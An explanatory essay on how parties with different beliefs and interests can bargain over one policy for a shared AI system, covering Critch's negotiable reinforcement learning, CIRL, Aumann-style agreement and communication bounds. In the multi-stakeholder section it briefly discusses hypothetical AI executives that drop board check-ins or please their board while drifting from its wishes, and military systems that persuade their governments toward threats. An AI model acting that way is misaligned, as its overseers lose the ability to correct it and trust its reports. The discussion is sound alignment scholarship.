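# How parties with different observations and interests can agree on one policy for a shared machine

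## The problem and the concepts it needs

A shared policy is a rule that two or more people, firms or states agree on in advance for how a machine acting for all of them should respond to whatever it observes. If the parties want and expect the same things, writing one is an engineering task. Usually they don't, so they have to bargain. The theory of how they might do so combines ideas from bargaining theory, social choice theory (the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision) and the mathematics of planning under uncertainty.

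Andrew Critch, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and at Berkeley, made that connection in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), which starts from two cases. In one, a couple buys a household robot and the two partners give it conflicting commands. In the other, two nations, allies or adversaries, consider jointly deploying an extremely powerful AI system. That system's behavior will reflect compromises between the nations, whether or not anyone has written them down.

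In both cases the parties can walk away and each get their own machine. For the couple, Critch foresees "domestic disputes between domestic robots". For the nations, it could mean an arms race in which each side has less time to make its own system safe. The question of whose values a jointly owned system ought to serve therefore arises only if the terms are good enough for both sides to want it. Slow or complicated bargaining also makes the parties more likely to give up and build separately.

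MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Critch's result, gives another reason to share. It argues that whose values a superintelligence serves matters much less than whether it serves anyone's. A developer who accepts this has little to gain from racing. But *New paper* also acknowledges that developers disagree widely about how hard it is to make a superintelligence serve anyone's values, and a developer who thinks it is easy will find the argument weak.

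The two-nation case is still hypothetical. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that major governments could set up one project for many current efforts to join. The company's more recent *People must remain in control of the future* calls for developers to keep competing, commercially and nationally, under common safety standards, which leaves separate machines as the default. More ordinary versions of the problem already exist. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), an AI agent usually has a developer, a deploying organisation, an operator and an end user, who all have some claim on its behaviour and may have conflicting interests. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, imagine products between these cases: office software controlled by a whole team, a set of household robots shared by a family, and a security system run jointly by several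 companies or countries.

The technical literature calls each of these claimants a principal. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that answer to different owners, defines a principal as an entity on whose behalf an agent acts and to whom the agent is accountable. "Party" is a plainer word for the same thing. In *MPAC* each party has its own agent, whereas Critch's parties share one. Both arrangements are difficult because nobody has the authority to impose a settlement when the parties conflict.

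### Describing one party's outlook

Time runs in steps numbered from 1 to $n$. At step $i$ the machine receives an observation $o_i$ (a camera image, a message, a meter reading) and then takes an action $a_i$. Its history $h_i$ is all observations up to and including that step and all actions before it. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each available action for every possible history. Often the policy puts all the probability on one action, but it may also randomise.

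A policy responds to whole histories because the latest observation is rarely enough. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot finding its way around an office building where some corridors look alike. If the robot reacted only to its current sensor readings, it would do the same thing in every corridor that looked the same. Its true location is part of the state of the world, meaning the facts that matter to the task, including those the machine cannot observe directly.

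The robot can assign a probability to each state. A prior is the set of these probabilities before the robot takes account of an observation, and a posterior is the set afterwards. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. An attempt to move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot west, but the robot stays put if the move would take it off the end of the row. The robot starts with a prior of one third on each of squares 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east, but before it looks, the probabilities for the four squares are about 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. It then looks and doesn't find the goal, which rules out square 3. Scaling up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one gives a posterior of 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45.

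The general rule behind this is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability that it gave to what happened, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. "Prior" and "posterior" are relative terms, since the posterior after one observation is the prior for the next. This is why Critch can write that the parties know one another's posteriors, while Critch and Russell write priors. Both mean the beliefs that the parties hold when they fix the policy, after each has heard what the other thinks.

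A party's utility function $U^j$ (with $j$ standing for the party, 1 or 2) gives a number to every complete sequence of states, and a higher number means a better course of events for that party. Its expected utility from a policy is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable the party thinks each sequence is if the machine follows that policy:

$$\mathbb{E}^{j}[U^{j};\pi] = \sum_{\bar{s}} \mathbb{P}^{j}(\bar{s};\pi)\,U^{j}(\bar{s})$$

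Here $\bar{s}$ is a whole sequence of states. The $j$ on $\mathbb{P}$ matters as much as the $j$ on $U$, because each party judges the policy by its own beliefs as well as its own wants.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, combines all of this. It is the standard model of a decision-maker who acts step by step without seeing the full state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Critch represents each party's whole outlook as a POMDP, $D^j$.

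| Part of the POMDP | What it describes | Same for both parties? |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{A}$ | the actions open to the machine | yes |
| $\mathcal{O}$ | the observations it can receive | yes |
| $n$ | the number of steps | yes |
| $\mathcal{S}^j$ | the states the world can be in | may differ |
| $T^j$ | how probable each next state is, given the present state and action | may differ |
| $\Omega^j$ | how probable each observation is, given the state | may differ |
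| $U^j$ | the utility of each sequence of states | may differ |

Each party also assigns probabilities to the possible starting states, and these may differ too. The first three rows have to match because otherwise a policy written for one party's POMDP would make no sense in the other's. Nothing else has to match, not even the lists of possible states. Two governments could describe the world in different terms and still negotiate, as long as they agree on what the machine can sense and do.

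The probability that party $j$ gives to a full run of states, observations and actions shows where the agreement enters:

$$\mathbb{P}^{j}(\bar{s},\bar{o},\bar{a};\pi) = q^{j}(\bar{s},\bar{o},\bar{a}) \times \prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi(a_i\mid h_i)$$

Here $q^j$ is the product of party $j$'s own probabilities for the first state, for each observation given the state, and for each next state given the current state and action. The other factor is the probability that the policy picks each action in turn. It does not depend on $j$ because the parties choose one policy together.

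Critch's model assumes that somebody has already solved the hard problem of making a machine serve one person faithfully. It also draws a sharp line between the machine and its environment, which Critch concedes is the wrong picture for a machine that others can copy or simulate. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018), the conference version of the work, keeps the name "negotiable reinforcement learning", but the machine does not learn by trial and error. It calculates its actions from models that the parties supply. One referee complained about this in the reviews on NIPS's page for *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and another raised the more serious objection that real parties may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough for the calculation.

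### A cake, a robot and two opinions about colour

All three papers use the same small example. Alice and Bob are about to get a cake, and they own a robot that will divide it. The robot looks at the cake once and then acts once, giving the whole cake to Alice, half to each, or the whole cake to Bob. Alice and Bob disagree about which colour the robot will see, though neither cares about the colour itself. Each knows everything about the other's opinions and tastes.

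| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the robot sees red | 90% | 10% |
| Probability that the robot sees green | 10% | 90% |
| Utility if Alice gets the whole cake | 30 | 0 |
| Utility if each gets half | 20 | 20 |
| Utility if Bob gets the whole cake | 0 | 30 |

Each of the two people values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither would swap a certain half for an even chance of getting the whole cake or nothing, because that gamble is worth only 15 on average.

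A policy here specifies what the robot does if it sees red and what it does if it sees green. With three divisions and two colours, there are nine deterministic policies, plus all the randomised ones.

The papers place the disagreement in different parts of the POMDP. In the versions by Critch and by Desai and colleagues, Alice and Bob agree about the cake but disagree about the robot's sensor, which may give the image a red or a green tint, so they differ in $\Omega^j$. Critch and Russell make the cake itself red or green, so the parties differ in the probabilities they assign to the first state. The numbers are the same either way, because they depend on how probable each party thinks each observation is.

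### What makes a policy efficient

Suppose the robot ignores the colour and tosses a fair coin to decide who gets the whole cake. Alice and Bob each expect $0.5 \times 30 = 15$. Always splitting the cake gives each of them 20. Both prefer the split, so the coin toss is wasteful, and we can reject it without deciding whose interests matter more.

Pareto optimality makes this a general test. A policy is Pareto optimal if no change to it can benefit one party without harming another. For a shared machine, the definition must also specify that each party judges the policy by its own beliefs and ex ante, which Desai and colleagues explain as before the agent has taken any actions. The test doesn't require those beliefs to be true, or guarantee that both parties will still like the policy once the robot has seen the cake.

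Critch's formal definition is slightly looser than the wording above. It counts $\pi$ as Pareto optimal if, for every other policy $\pi'$,

$$\mathbb{E}^1[U^1;\pi] \ge \mathbb{E}^1[U^1;\pi'] \quad\text{or}\quad \mathbb{E}^2[U^2;\pi] \ge \mathbb{E}^2[U^2;\pi'].$$

This means no other policy is strictly better for both parties. Economists call this weak Pareto optimality, and Desai and colleagues use it too. Critch and Russell use the strong form, under which any gain for one party must make another worse off.

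The weak and strong tests give different results only when a party is indifferent between outcomes. If Alice valued half a cake as much as a whole one, always giving her the whole cake would pass the weak test, because nothing could make her better off, but fail the strong test, because a split would help Bob without making her worse off. With the utilities in the table, always giving Alice the whole cake passes both tests.

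So neither form requires fairness. Critch points out that a policy of maximising player 1's utility "without regard for player 2" is Pareto optimal, and that two nations would be unlikely to agree to it. One of the NIPS referees doubted that human parties would insist on Pareto optimality at all, because people often seem to prefer a fair arrangement that wastes something to an efficient one that is unfair to them.

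That is a good objection to adopting a policy merely because it is efficient, but a weaker one to using efficiency only to rule policies out. If a policy fails even the weak test, both parties expect some other policy to serve them better. They might still reject that other policy because it widens the gap between them, but then they care about the gap, and their utility functions ought to include it.

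### The order of the work

Critch ends with a list of open problems ranked by difficulty. Parties who want a shared policy would face them in a different order, because solving some depends on solving others.

1. Do they need to bargain at all, or can one set of beliefs and one utility function stand for everyone?
2. Why do they disagree? If Alice has seen something that Bob hasn't, Bob should want to hear about it before he signs anything. If they have seen the same things and still differ, talking may not help.
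3. Which policies can nobody improve for everyone at once? Critch's theorem answers this: such a policy gives growing priority to the party whose beliefs predict the machine's observations better.
4. Should the parties accept a policy that amounts to a bet between them, when their beliefs cannot both be right?
5. Which of the efficient policies should they pick? That depends partly on each party's fallback, meaning what it gets if there is no agreement.
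6. Are they telling the truth? A party may gain by exaggerating its fallback or by misreporting its beliefs.
7. Will the agreement last once the machine is running and one of them can see that it is losing?

All seven questions assume a single machine. If each party instead sends its own learned model to act or negotiate for it, as in *MPAC*, there may be no common policy to write down, and the question becomes how the models will behave when they interact. Experiments can partly answer this for language models that already negotiate on people's behalf.

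## Deciding whether the parties can be treated as one

The best-developed theory of how to make a machine do what people want covers only the case of one person. If Alice and Bob could be treated as one person, they could use that theory unchanged, without bargaining. Whether they can be treated this way depends on the theory's assumptions.

### One human, one robot

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their behavior. In its original form, the robot only watches and assumes the human acts as if the robot weren't there. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a game (CIRL) that the human and the robot play on the same side.

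The game opens with a random draw of a starting state $s_0$ and a parameter $\theta$, which encodes what the human wants. The human sees $\theta$ and the robot doesn't, but both know the probabilities $P_0$ behind the draw. At each step both see the current state, both act, and each sees what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, $R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)$, where $a^H_t$ is the human's action and $a^R_t$ the robot's. The best pair of policies maximises

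$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big]$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Since the robot gains only when the human does, the human has a reason to teach it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$, and makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips, and the robot starts out thinking every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human acting alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expects this learns only that $\theta$ is above 0.5, so it assumes the average, 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that the human has no preference and makes 50 of each,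 worth 50. The human's own items are then worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that any such game reduces to a POMDP with a single decision-maker. The robot can act optimally by tracking the current state and its own probabilities for $\theta$. The resulting POMDP stays fairly small because $\theta$ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the same fact to cut the computation by an exponential factor. Its method also lets the robot work with a human who doesn't act perfectly rationally, but it still handles only one human.

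### What a second person changes

In CIRL, the robot knows what to aim for once it learns $\theta$. The cake robot already knows both utility functions but still can't choose a division, because the one that is best for Alice is worst for Bob. It needs a way to trade Alice's utility against Bob's, which watching them for longer wouldn't provide.

The human and the robot in CIRL also start from the same $P_0$ and the same account of how the world responds to their actions, so no one has to choose whose probabilities to use. Alice and Bob disagree about the probability of red, so someone must choose which probability their robot uses. If it uses Alice's, it plans with a probability that Bob considers mistaken, and if it averages the two to get 50%, it plans with one that neither of them believes.

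A human who misleads a CIRL robot about $\theta$ hurts only themselves, but when a robot serves several parties, one of them can gain by lying. Suppose Alice and Bob tell their robot to maximise the sum of their utilities. If both report honestly, it halves the cake, for a total of 40, compared with 30 if one of them gets it all. But if Alice claims that a whole cake is worth 50 to her, the robot gives her all of it, and her true utility is 30 instead of 20.

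CIRL also doesn't include an option for users to walk away. With one user it doesn't need to, because as long as the robot can stand idle, its best plan can't leave that user expecting less than if it did nothing. This protection no longer holds with two users. If Alice's weight is high enough, the best plan is always to hand her the cake, and Bob would do better with a robot of his own.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest an extension in which the robot maximises the collective utility of several humans with competing objectives. They compare it to mechanism design, the study of rules that produce good outcomes among self-interested people. Researchers have since built models of this kind, called multi-principal assistance games. But maximising collective utility assumes that the group has a single objective.

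### When a group can count as one principal

Sometimes it does. Suppose Alice and Bob hold the same beliefs and have agreed on fixed priority weights $w^1$ and $w^2$. Then for any policy $\pi$

$$w^1\,\mathbb{E}[U^1;\pi]+w^2\,\mathbb{E}[U^2;\pi]=\mathbb{E}[\,w^1U^1+w^2U^2;\pi]$$

An imaginary person with the utility function $w^1U^1+w^2U^2$ would maximise the right-hand side. A machine that plans well for one user can therefore plan for the pair without changing how it plans. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives conditions under which a group's choices must take this form.

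So the parties can be treated as one if they share their beliefs and can settle on fixed weights. When their beliefs differ, the two expectations on the left use different probabilities and can't be combined, and treating the parties as one can lose something of value. For example, a robot could give the cake to Alice if it sees red and to Bob if it sees green. By their own beliefs, this policy is worth 27 to each of them, compared with 20 for splitting the cake, but no imaginary single person who thinks both colours possible would choose it.

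Passing the test solves the planning problem but little else. Alice can still exaggerate, and Bob can still leave if his weight is too low. Only groups whose members already want the same thing avoid all of these problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention earlier work on that case, in which a robot watches several people who all pursue one reward function.

Most organisations fall somewhere in between. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, count an institution as a single stakeholder if it is aligned and organised enough internally for an AI system to model it as one human. They write that it is an open research question when this condition holds, but the test gives at least part of an answer. A company whose owners have accepted a voting rule and broadly agree about how their market works comes close to meeting the condition.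 A coalition government that disagrees about whether a policy will cause inflation probably doesn't, even if its ministers get along well.

### Four ways to delegate

Critch and Krueger sort the possible arrangements by the number of human stakeholders and the number of AI systems, with the humans always first.

| Case | Who delegates to what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | one stakeholder to one system | the human and the robot making office supplies |
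| Single/multi | one stakeholder to several systems | one owner with a fleet of delivery robots |
| Multi/single | several stakeholders to one system | Alice, Bob and the cake robot |
| Multi/multi | several stakeholders to several systems | firms whose separate agents coordinate under *MPAC*; also the subject of delegation games |

Counting the machines is no easier than counting the people, because a set of interacting programs can be counted as several systems or as one composite system. Critch and Krueger think both views may be useful.

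A case can also change after the machine exists. Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis is that soon after someone learns to delegate effectively to one powerful system, others will want a share in controlling it, because so much depends on it, or will want to copy it. They argue that its creators can make money by selling copies and that rival research groups will try to reproduce what it can do.

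The creators may also disagree with each other. They may never have discussed how to use the system, because they weren't sure they would succeed or didn't know how it would work. A team can therefore be treated as one party while it builds the system, but perhaps not once the system works. This is a practical reason to write the shared policy early, when the partners know less about who would win a dispute.

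It is less clear how much of this needs technical preparation. As hopeful examples, Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, which banned ozone-destroying chemicals 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and the internet's technical standards, which a community with no formal hierarchy settled by rough consensus. Their cautionary examples are the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which arose from interactions between competing firms' trading algorithms, and the First World War, in which generals had not adapted to the weapons of the previous hundred years. The ozone case is encouraging only if there are years to spare between noticing a problem and having to solve it. Critch and Krueger make no prediction, but argue that it is wise, as a precaution, to work out solutions for many stakeholders and many systems before anyone urgently needs them.

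### Is it enough to align each machine with its own user?

*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) calls contributions to alignment "generally unhelpful" to existential safety, by which it means preventing AI from posing risks on the scale of human extinction. One reason it gives is that aligning each system with its own user isn't enough, and another is that progress on alignment brings deployment forward. Both claims drew long replies, many of them from Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human preferences.

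The argument about speed is clearest in an exchange between Critch and Christiano about a neighbouring field, which tries to make systems behave well in situations unlike their training. Critch thinks that developers release a product once it is reliable enough. Better methods would then lead to an earlier release of a product about as reliable as before. Christiano proposed instead that developers release when the sum of several qualities, such as reliability and speed, passes a threshold. On that model, better methods make the released product more reliable but somewhat slower. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in practice that one can treat it as the only factor. Both argued from general impressions of how companies behave, and we would learn more from a record of actual release decisions than from either model.

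Another commenter, Nisan, accepted that alignment research might speed up deployment but saw benefits that could outweigh this. If good methods exist, the public can reasonably demand that companies use them. And researchers may need to learn how to make an agent do what one person wants before they can build one that helps two people draw up a contract within limits set by a third.

On sufficiency, Christiano replied that if each system serves its user, there are two ordinary ways to extend this to many people. The same techniques can make a system serve an existing organisation, such as a firm or government, instead of an individual. Or each person can have an assistant, and the assistants can deal with one another in markets and democracies as people do now. Aligned systems could also help people negotiate and draft agreements. Critch was not reassured, arguing that "turning up the volume"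 on everybody's individual power doesn't make a society healthier and might hasten a destructive outcome. Critch wants systems that fit into society, meaning that outsiders can see what they do and can see that it is beneficial and fair, because otherwise people will fight over those questions.

Christiano's first route works where an institution has already done what the test requires. A company has a board and a voting rule, so someone can give the machine instructions. A couple has no such procedure, and neither do two rival states. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, was not convinced by Critch's ranking of priorities, but she saw this difficulty. If a few single-user systems are to serve a whole population, someone has to decide which inputs fairly represent it. That means working out by hand how to combine people's preferences, and a powerful optimiser could magnify any mistake.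 Anyone who hijacked the interface would also have enormous power.

The second route depends on how well the assistants bargain. Critch returned to this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which tells stories of human extinction in which no single person or machine is the cause. In an example from the discussion beneath the post, a company's automated chief executive checks in regularly with its board. The check-ins are slow and competitors are skipping theirs, so the board tells the machine to stop checking in. Every board wishes they would all slow down, but they fail to reach a deal. Critch called this a failure of bargaining. Christiano considered it a plain failure of alignment, because alignment research is supposed to prevent a machine from keeping its board content while drifting from what the board wants. In his view, an aligned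 executive would have told the board where things were heading.

Carl Shulman, another participant in the 2021 discussion, thought that reasonably good alignment with individual users would remove most of the risk. He reasoned that governments would have advisers that warned them of a coming catastrophe, and that the great powers are few enough to strike a bargain. A different commenter raised the harder case of military systems that serve their governments in good faith but bargain badly, lock themselves into threats, and persuade their governments that this is the best strategy. Shulman doubted that leaders would hand irreversible control to such incompetent systems, and expected a capable system to forecast the danger.

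Critch has to show that a disaster could happen even though each machine does what its user would want on reflection, and that technical research done now would prevent it. The military case comes closer to this than the board case, which meets the first requirement only if a machine that obeys an order to hurry still counts as aligned.

Christiano's side has to show that assistants will be good negotiators by the time people depend on them, and that the parties will trust them to negotiate. The assistants also have to be available early enough, because two countries cannot use a superintelligence to negotiate the terms for building it, though they might use something weaker. Shulman suspected that the more important coordination problems arise between humans while they are still developing the systems.

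The two sides agree more about shared machines than about anything else. Christiano agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically successful at bargaining. Kosoy thought single-user systems could plausibly design their own more cooperative successors, but still granted that serving several users with one AI takes extra research on how to balance their goals and deal with their incentives. Alice and Bob are in this situation, and if they sent assistants to agree on a policy, the assistants would start from Alice's and Bob's existing beliefs and utilities and would still have to find a Pareto optimal policy.

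### Aligned with whom?

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, builds multiple principals into the definition of alignment. The paper starts from the economics of delegation, where one person acts on another's behalf and may know more or want something else. LaCroix argues that an alignment problem can arise whenever a person delegates a task to an AI system whose objective differs from the person's true objective, or when the two have different information. Failures fall along three axes: objectives, information and principals. A system can do well on the first two and still fail on the third by serving one group at another's expense. Calling a complex system aligned therefore makes sense only if one specifies with whom and how closely.

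Critch's 2017 model assumes there are no problems on the first two axes and addresses the third. LaCroix would object to separating the axes, because they interact. Adding people makes the objective harder to specify, and a more complex objective can make the system harder to check. LaCroix expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect a wider variety of people. LaCroix cites AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a success due partly to its narrow target. The prediction is plausible, but one favourable example doesn't test it, and LaCroix presents it as a structural claim, not a theorem.

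LaCroix also argues that there are no usable "human values" to align with, because the set of preferences that everyone shares shrinks towards nothing as more people join. That is a good reason not to look for unanimity, but people can agree on a policy without sharing the same preferences. For example, Alice and Bob each want the whole cake, but both prefer a guaranteed half to a coin toss for the whole cake.

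A more practical complaint is that current training methods mostly fit a model to people's average preferences, which hides their disagreements. An average is one choice of fixed weights, and often nobody has negotiated it. LaCroix describes alternatives that keep the disagreement visible: "jury learning", which models several evaluators separately, and the "Habermas Machine", which is meant to approximate structured democratic debate.

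Other researchers want to stop using the individual system as the unit. *Aligning what?*, an undated entry in an online review of AI safety research, covers attempts to treat institutions, markets, cultures and the competing drives within one AI as things that need aligning. It lists Richard Ngo, Emmett Shear and Jan Kulveit among those involved and estimates the whole effort at five to ten full-time people. If these researchers are right that a single AI can contain competing drives, counting it as one system is also an approximation.

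LaCroix also asks who gets to be a party. He separates shareholders, who build, run, use or profit from a system, from stakeholders, whom it affects. In predictive policing, software trained on arrest records sends officers back to the neighbourhoods where they had made the most arrests, and the residents have the least opportunity to correct it. Critch's theory takes the list of parties as given, so a policy could be Pareto optimal for a police department and its software supplier and still make life worse for everyone in the neighbourhood it sends officers to.

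## Separating differences in observation from differences in prior belief

Alice says the robot will see red with probability 90%, and Bob says 10%. How they should handle this disagreement depends on how they arrived at those numbers.

Suppose Alice and Bob have told each other everything relevant and neither has changed their probabilities, so the remaining difference is in their priors. Giving the whole cake to Alice on red and to Bob on green then still has a value of 27 to each of them, compared with 20 for halving it, and Critch shows that no other policy is better for both.

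Now suppose that both began at 50% and each then saw one sign that the other didn't. Alice's sign was nine times as likely if the robot was going to see red, and Bob's was nine times as likely if it was going to see green. By Bayes' rule, Alice's odds on red went from 1 to 1 up to 9 to 1, which is 90%, and Bob's went down to 1 to 9, which is 10%. If the signs are independent once the colour is given, someone who knows about both multiplies the starting odds by both ratios:

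$$1\times 9\times \tfrac{1}{9}=1$$

So the two signs cancel, and Alice and Bob are both back at 50%. The same policy is now worth 15 to each, and they should halve the cake. The policy can't beat halving for both of them at any probability $p$ of red that they share, because it is worth $30p$ to Alice and $30(1-p)$ to Bob, which totals 30, while halving totals 40.

The two sources of disagreement can also combine. Alice might have started at 75% and Bob at 25%. Each might then have seen a weaker sign, one that was three times as likely under the colour they already favoured. They would still announce 90% and 10%.

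| Where the 90% and 10% came from | Probability of red after pooling (Alice, Bob) | Value of the colour policy to each | Value of halving to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled priors | 90%, 10% | 27 | 20 |
| Both started at 50%, then saw opposite 9-to-1 signs | 50%, 50% | 15 | 20 |
| Started at 75% and 25%, then saw opposite 3-to-1 signs | 75%, 25% | 22.50 | 20 |

Alice may not need to see Bob's sign to take account of it. If she knows that he also started at 50% and has seen one independent sign, she can work out from his figure of 10% how strong it was. His eagerness to have the cake on green also gives her a hint. Critch expects parties to revise their beliefs in this way as they bargain.

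### Aumann's theorem

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people update by Bayes' rule from a common prior, and their posteriors $p$ and $q$ for the same event are common knowledge, then $p=q$. Common knowledge means that both know the two numbers, both know that both know them, and so on without end. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that this holds even if neither person knows what sort of evidence the other has.

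The proof is short. List all the possible states of the world. Alice's information sorts them into groups, where she can't tell apart the states within a group, and Bob's information sorts them into different groups. Let $M$ be the smallest set of states that contains the true one and doesn't cut through any group of either person. Anything that is common knowledge holds everywhere in $M$. So if it is common knowledge that Alice's posterior is $p$, she would have the posterior $p$ in every one of her groups inside $M$. The probability of the event given $M$ is a weighted average of those posteriors, so it is also $p$. The same argument with Bob's groups gives $q$. Both are the same quantity, calculated from the same prior:

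$$p=P(\text{event}\mid M)=q$$

Both assumptions are needed. If the priors differ, Alice and Bob can assign different probabilities to the event given $M$, and the last step fails. If the posteriors aren't common knowledge, Alice's posterior may vary from group to group within $M$, so the average needn't equal her actual posterior.

For the cake, this means two people who both started at 50% can't keep saying 90% and 10% once they have shared everything they know. If they do, they had different priors, one has misunderstood or disbelieved the other, or one isn't updating by Bayes' rule.

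### How announcements bring beliefs together

John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis (1982) described a process by which two people can reach the agreement in Aumann's theorem. The two take turns announcing their current probabilities, and each revises after hearing the other. By Aaronson's account, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that with a common prior and finitely many states, the announcements always reach a consensus after finitely many steps.

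Suppose the cake comes from one of four bakeries, all equally likely, and the robot will see the color red if it comes from bakery 2 or 3. Alice knows whether the cake comes from the first two bakeries or the last two. Bob knows only whether it comes from bakery 4. Each knows which question the other can answer. The cake actually comes from bakery 1.

| Announced probability of red | Why | What the listener learns |
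|---|---|---|
| Alice: 1/2 | It is bakery 1 or 2 | Nothing, because she would say 1/2 for the last two as well |
| Bob: 2/3 | It is bakery 1, 2 or 3 | It isn't bakery 4 |
| Alice: 1/2 | It is still bakery 1 or 2 | It isn't bakery 3, because then she would now be certain of red |
| Bob: 1/2 | It is bakery 1 or 2 | Nothing more, and they agree |

Alice says the same thing twice, and Bob changes his mind because she didn't change hers.

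However, people can agree on a probability without pooling what they know. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a card that is equally likely to be black or white, and the robot will see red exactly when the cards match. Each gives red a probability of 50%, so they agree immediately and would learn nothing from announcing further probabilities. If they showed each other their cards, they would know for certain whether the robot will see red.

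Aaronson also points out that, with a common prior, someone who has just announced a probability should expect the other person's next figure to equal it on average. When Bob says 2/3 in the bakery case, he considers three bakeries equally likely. In two of them Alice will answer 1/2 and in the third she will answer 1, which averages 2/3. Aaronson's own example is an argument about whether anyone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050. Bob says 5% and Alice replies 90%. She should then expect Bob's next figure to be about 90%, perhaps 85% or 95% depending on what else he knows. Hardly anyone expects this when they start an argument. Parties to a shared machine could use this as a quick test. If Alice expects Bob to barely move, she doesn't think the two of them are sharing evidence from a common starting point.

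### How long the conversation has to be

Aaronson suspected that honest, rational people might fail to agree because the conversation would take absurdly long. He found that it wouldn't. Say that two people approximately agree if their estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability at least $1-\delta$, judged by their common prior. Then

$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^{2}}$$

announcements are always enough, however much each person knows. For estimates within 1/4 of each other with probability at least 3/4, that is 64 announcements. Tightening the target to within 0.05 with probability 95% raises the limit to 8,000.

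The proof tracks the square of each person's estimate, averaged over the common prior. When one person speaks and the other updates,

$$\overline{E_{\text{listener}}^{2}}-\overline{E_{\text{speaker}}^{2}}=\overline{(E_{\text{listener}}-E_{\text{speaker}})^{2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. As long as the two are more than $\varepsilon$ apart with probability at least $\delta$, the right-hand side is more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$, so each announcement raises the average square by at least that much. But estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the average square can't exceed 1, and the number of steps is limited.

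The announcements needn't be precise either. Aaronson imagines an outsider who shares the prior and hears the conversation but has no private information. Each speaker only needs to say whether their estimate is well above the outsider's, well below it, or close to it. The number of messages still grows in proportion to $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$, but the proof allows up to 3,072 times as many, a constant Aaronson didn't try to reduce.

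Computation is a bigger obstacle than communication. Aaronson gives a procedure that lets people with limited computing power imitate perfect Bayesians, but the computation it needs is exponential in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$. Even if the two people only need to come within 1/4 of each other with probability 3/4, that expression is 262,144. Aaronson calls the procedure impractical and expects that others can improve it. The procedure also doesn't guarantee that what people agree on is true. If their shared prior is badly mistaken, the true state may be one of the cases the prior treats as rare, in which they still disagree.

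Still, if limits on conversation don't explain lasting disagreement, Aaronson concludes, attention has to return to where differences in priors come from.

### Agreement without a common prior

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Aran Nayebi (2025) asked how long people and capable AI systems would need to coordinate, and when the computation would be feasible. The model does not assume that the agents share a prior. The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), covers $N$ agents, human or artificial, and $M$ tasks. Each task has up to $D$ possible states and an objective that gives every state a score from 0 to 1. The agents exchange messages until, for every task, every pair of agents has expected scores within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability above $1-\delta$.

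The prior distance $\nu$ measures how far apart two agents' prior beliefs are. If each agent has a single prior, $\nu$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each state. With settled priors about the cake, $\nu$ is $|0.9-0.1|+|0.1-0.9|=1.6$, out of a maximum of 2. It is zero only if the priors are the same.

Nayebi proves three lower bounds on how many bits the agents must exchange in the worst case. Each bound shows how the minimum number of bits grows, leaving out constant factors.

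| Kind of procedure | Bits needed grow at least in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Any procedure | $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Procedures that bring the agents' beliefs closer together than their priors were, by a set margin | $MN^2(\nu+\log(1/\varepsilon))$ |
| Procedures in which agents first build a common prior in a particular way, and each bit shifts the likelihoods by a limited factor | $MN^2(D\nu+\log(1/\varepsilon))$ |

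The term $D\nu$ is the important one for Alice and Bob. If their priors are the same, $\nu$ is zero and the size of the task doesn't matter, as in Aaronson's result. If their priors differ, the communication this kind of procedure requires grows with the number of states, which doubles with every additional yes-or-no fact that matters. Twenty such facts give about a million states, and fifty give about $10^{15}$. Two computers can easily exchange a million bits, but two delegations can't, and $10^{15}$ bits is a lot even for the computers.

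Nayebi also gives a procedure that reaches agreement within a number of messages proportional to

$$MN^2D+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

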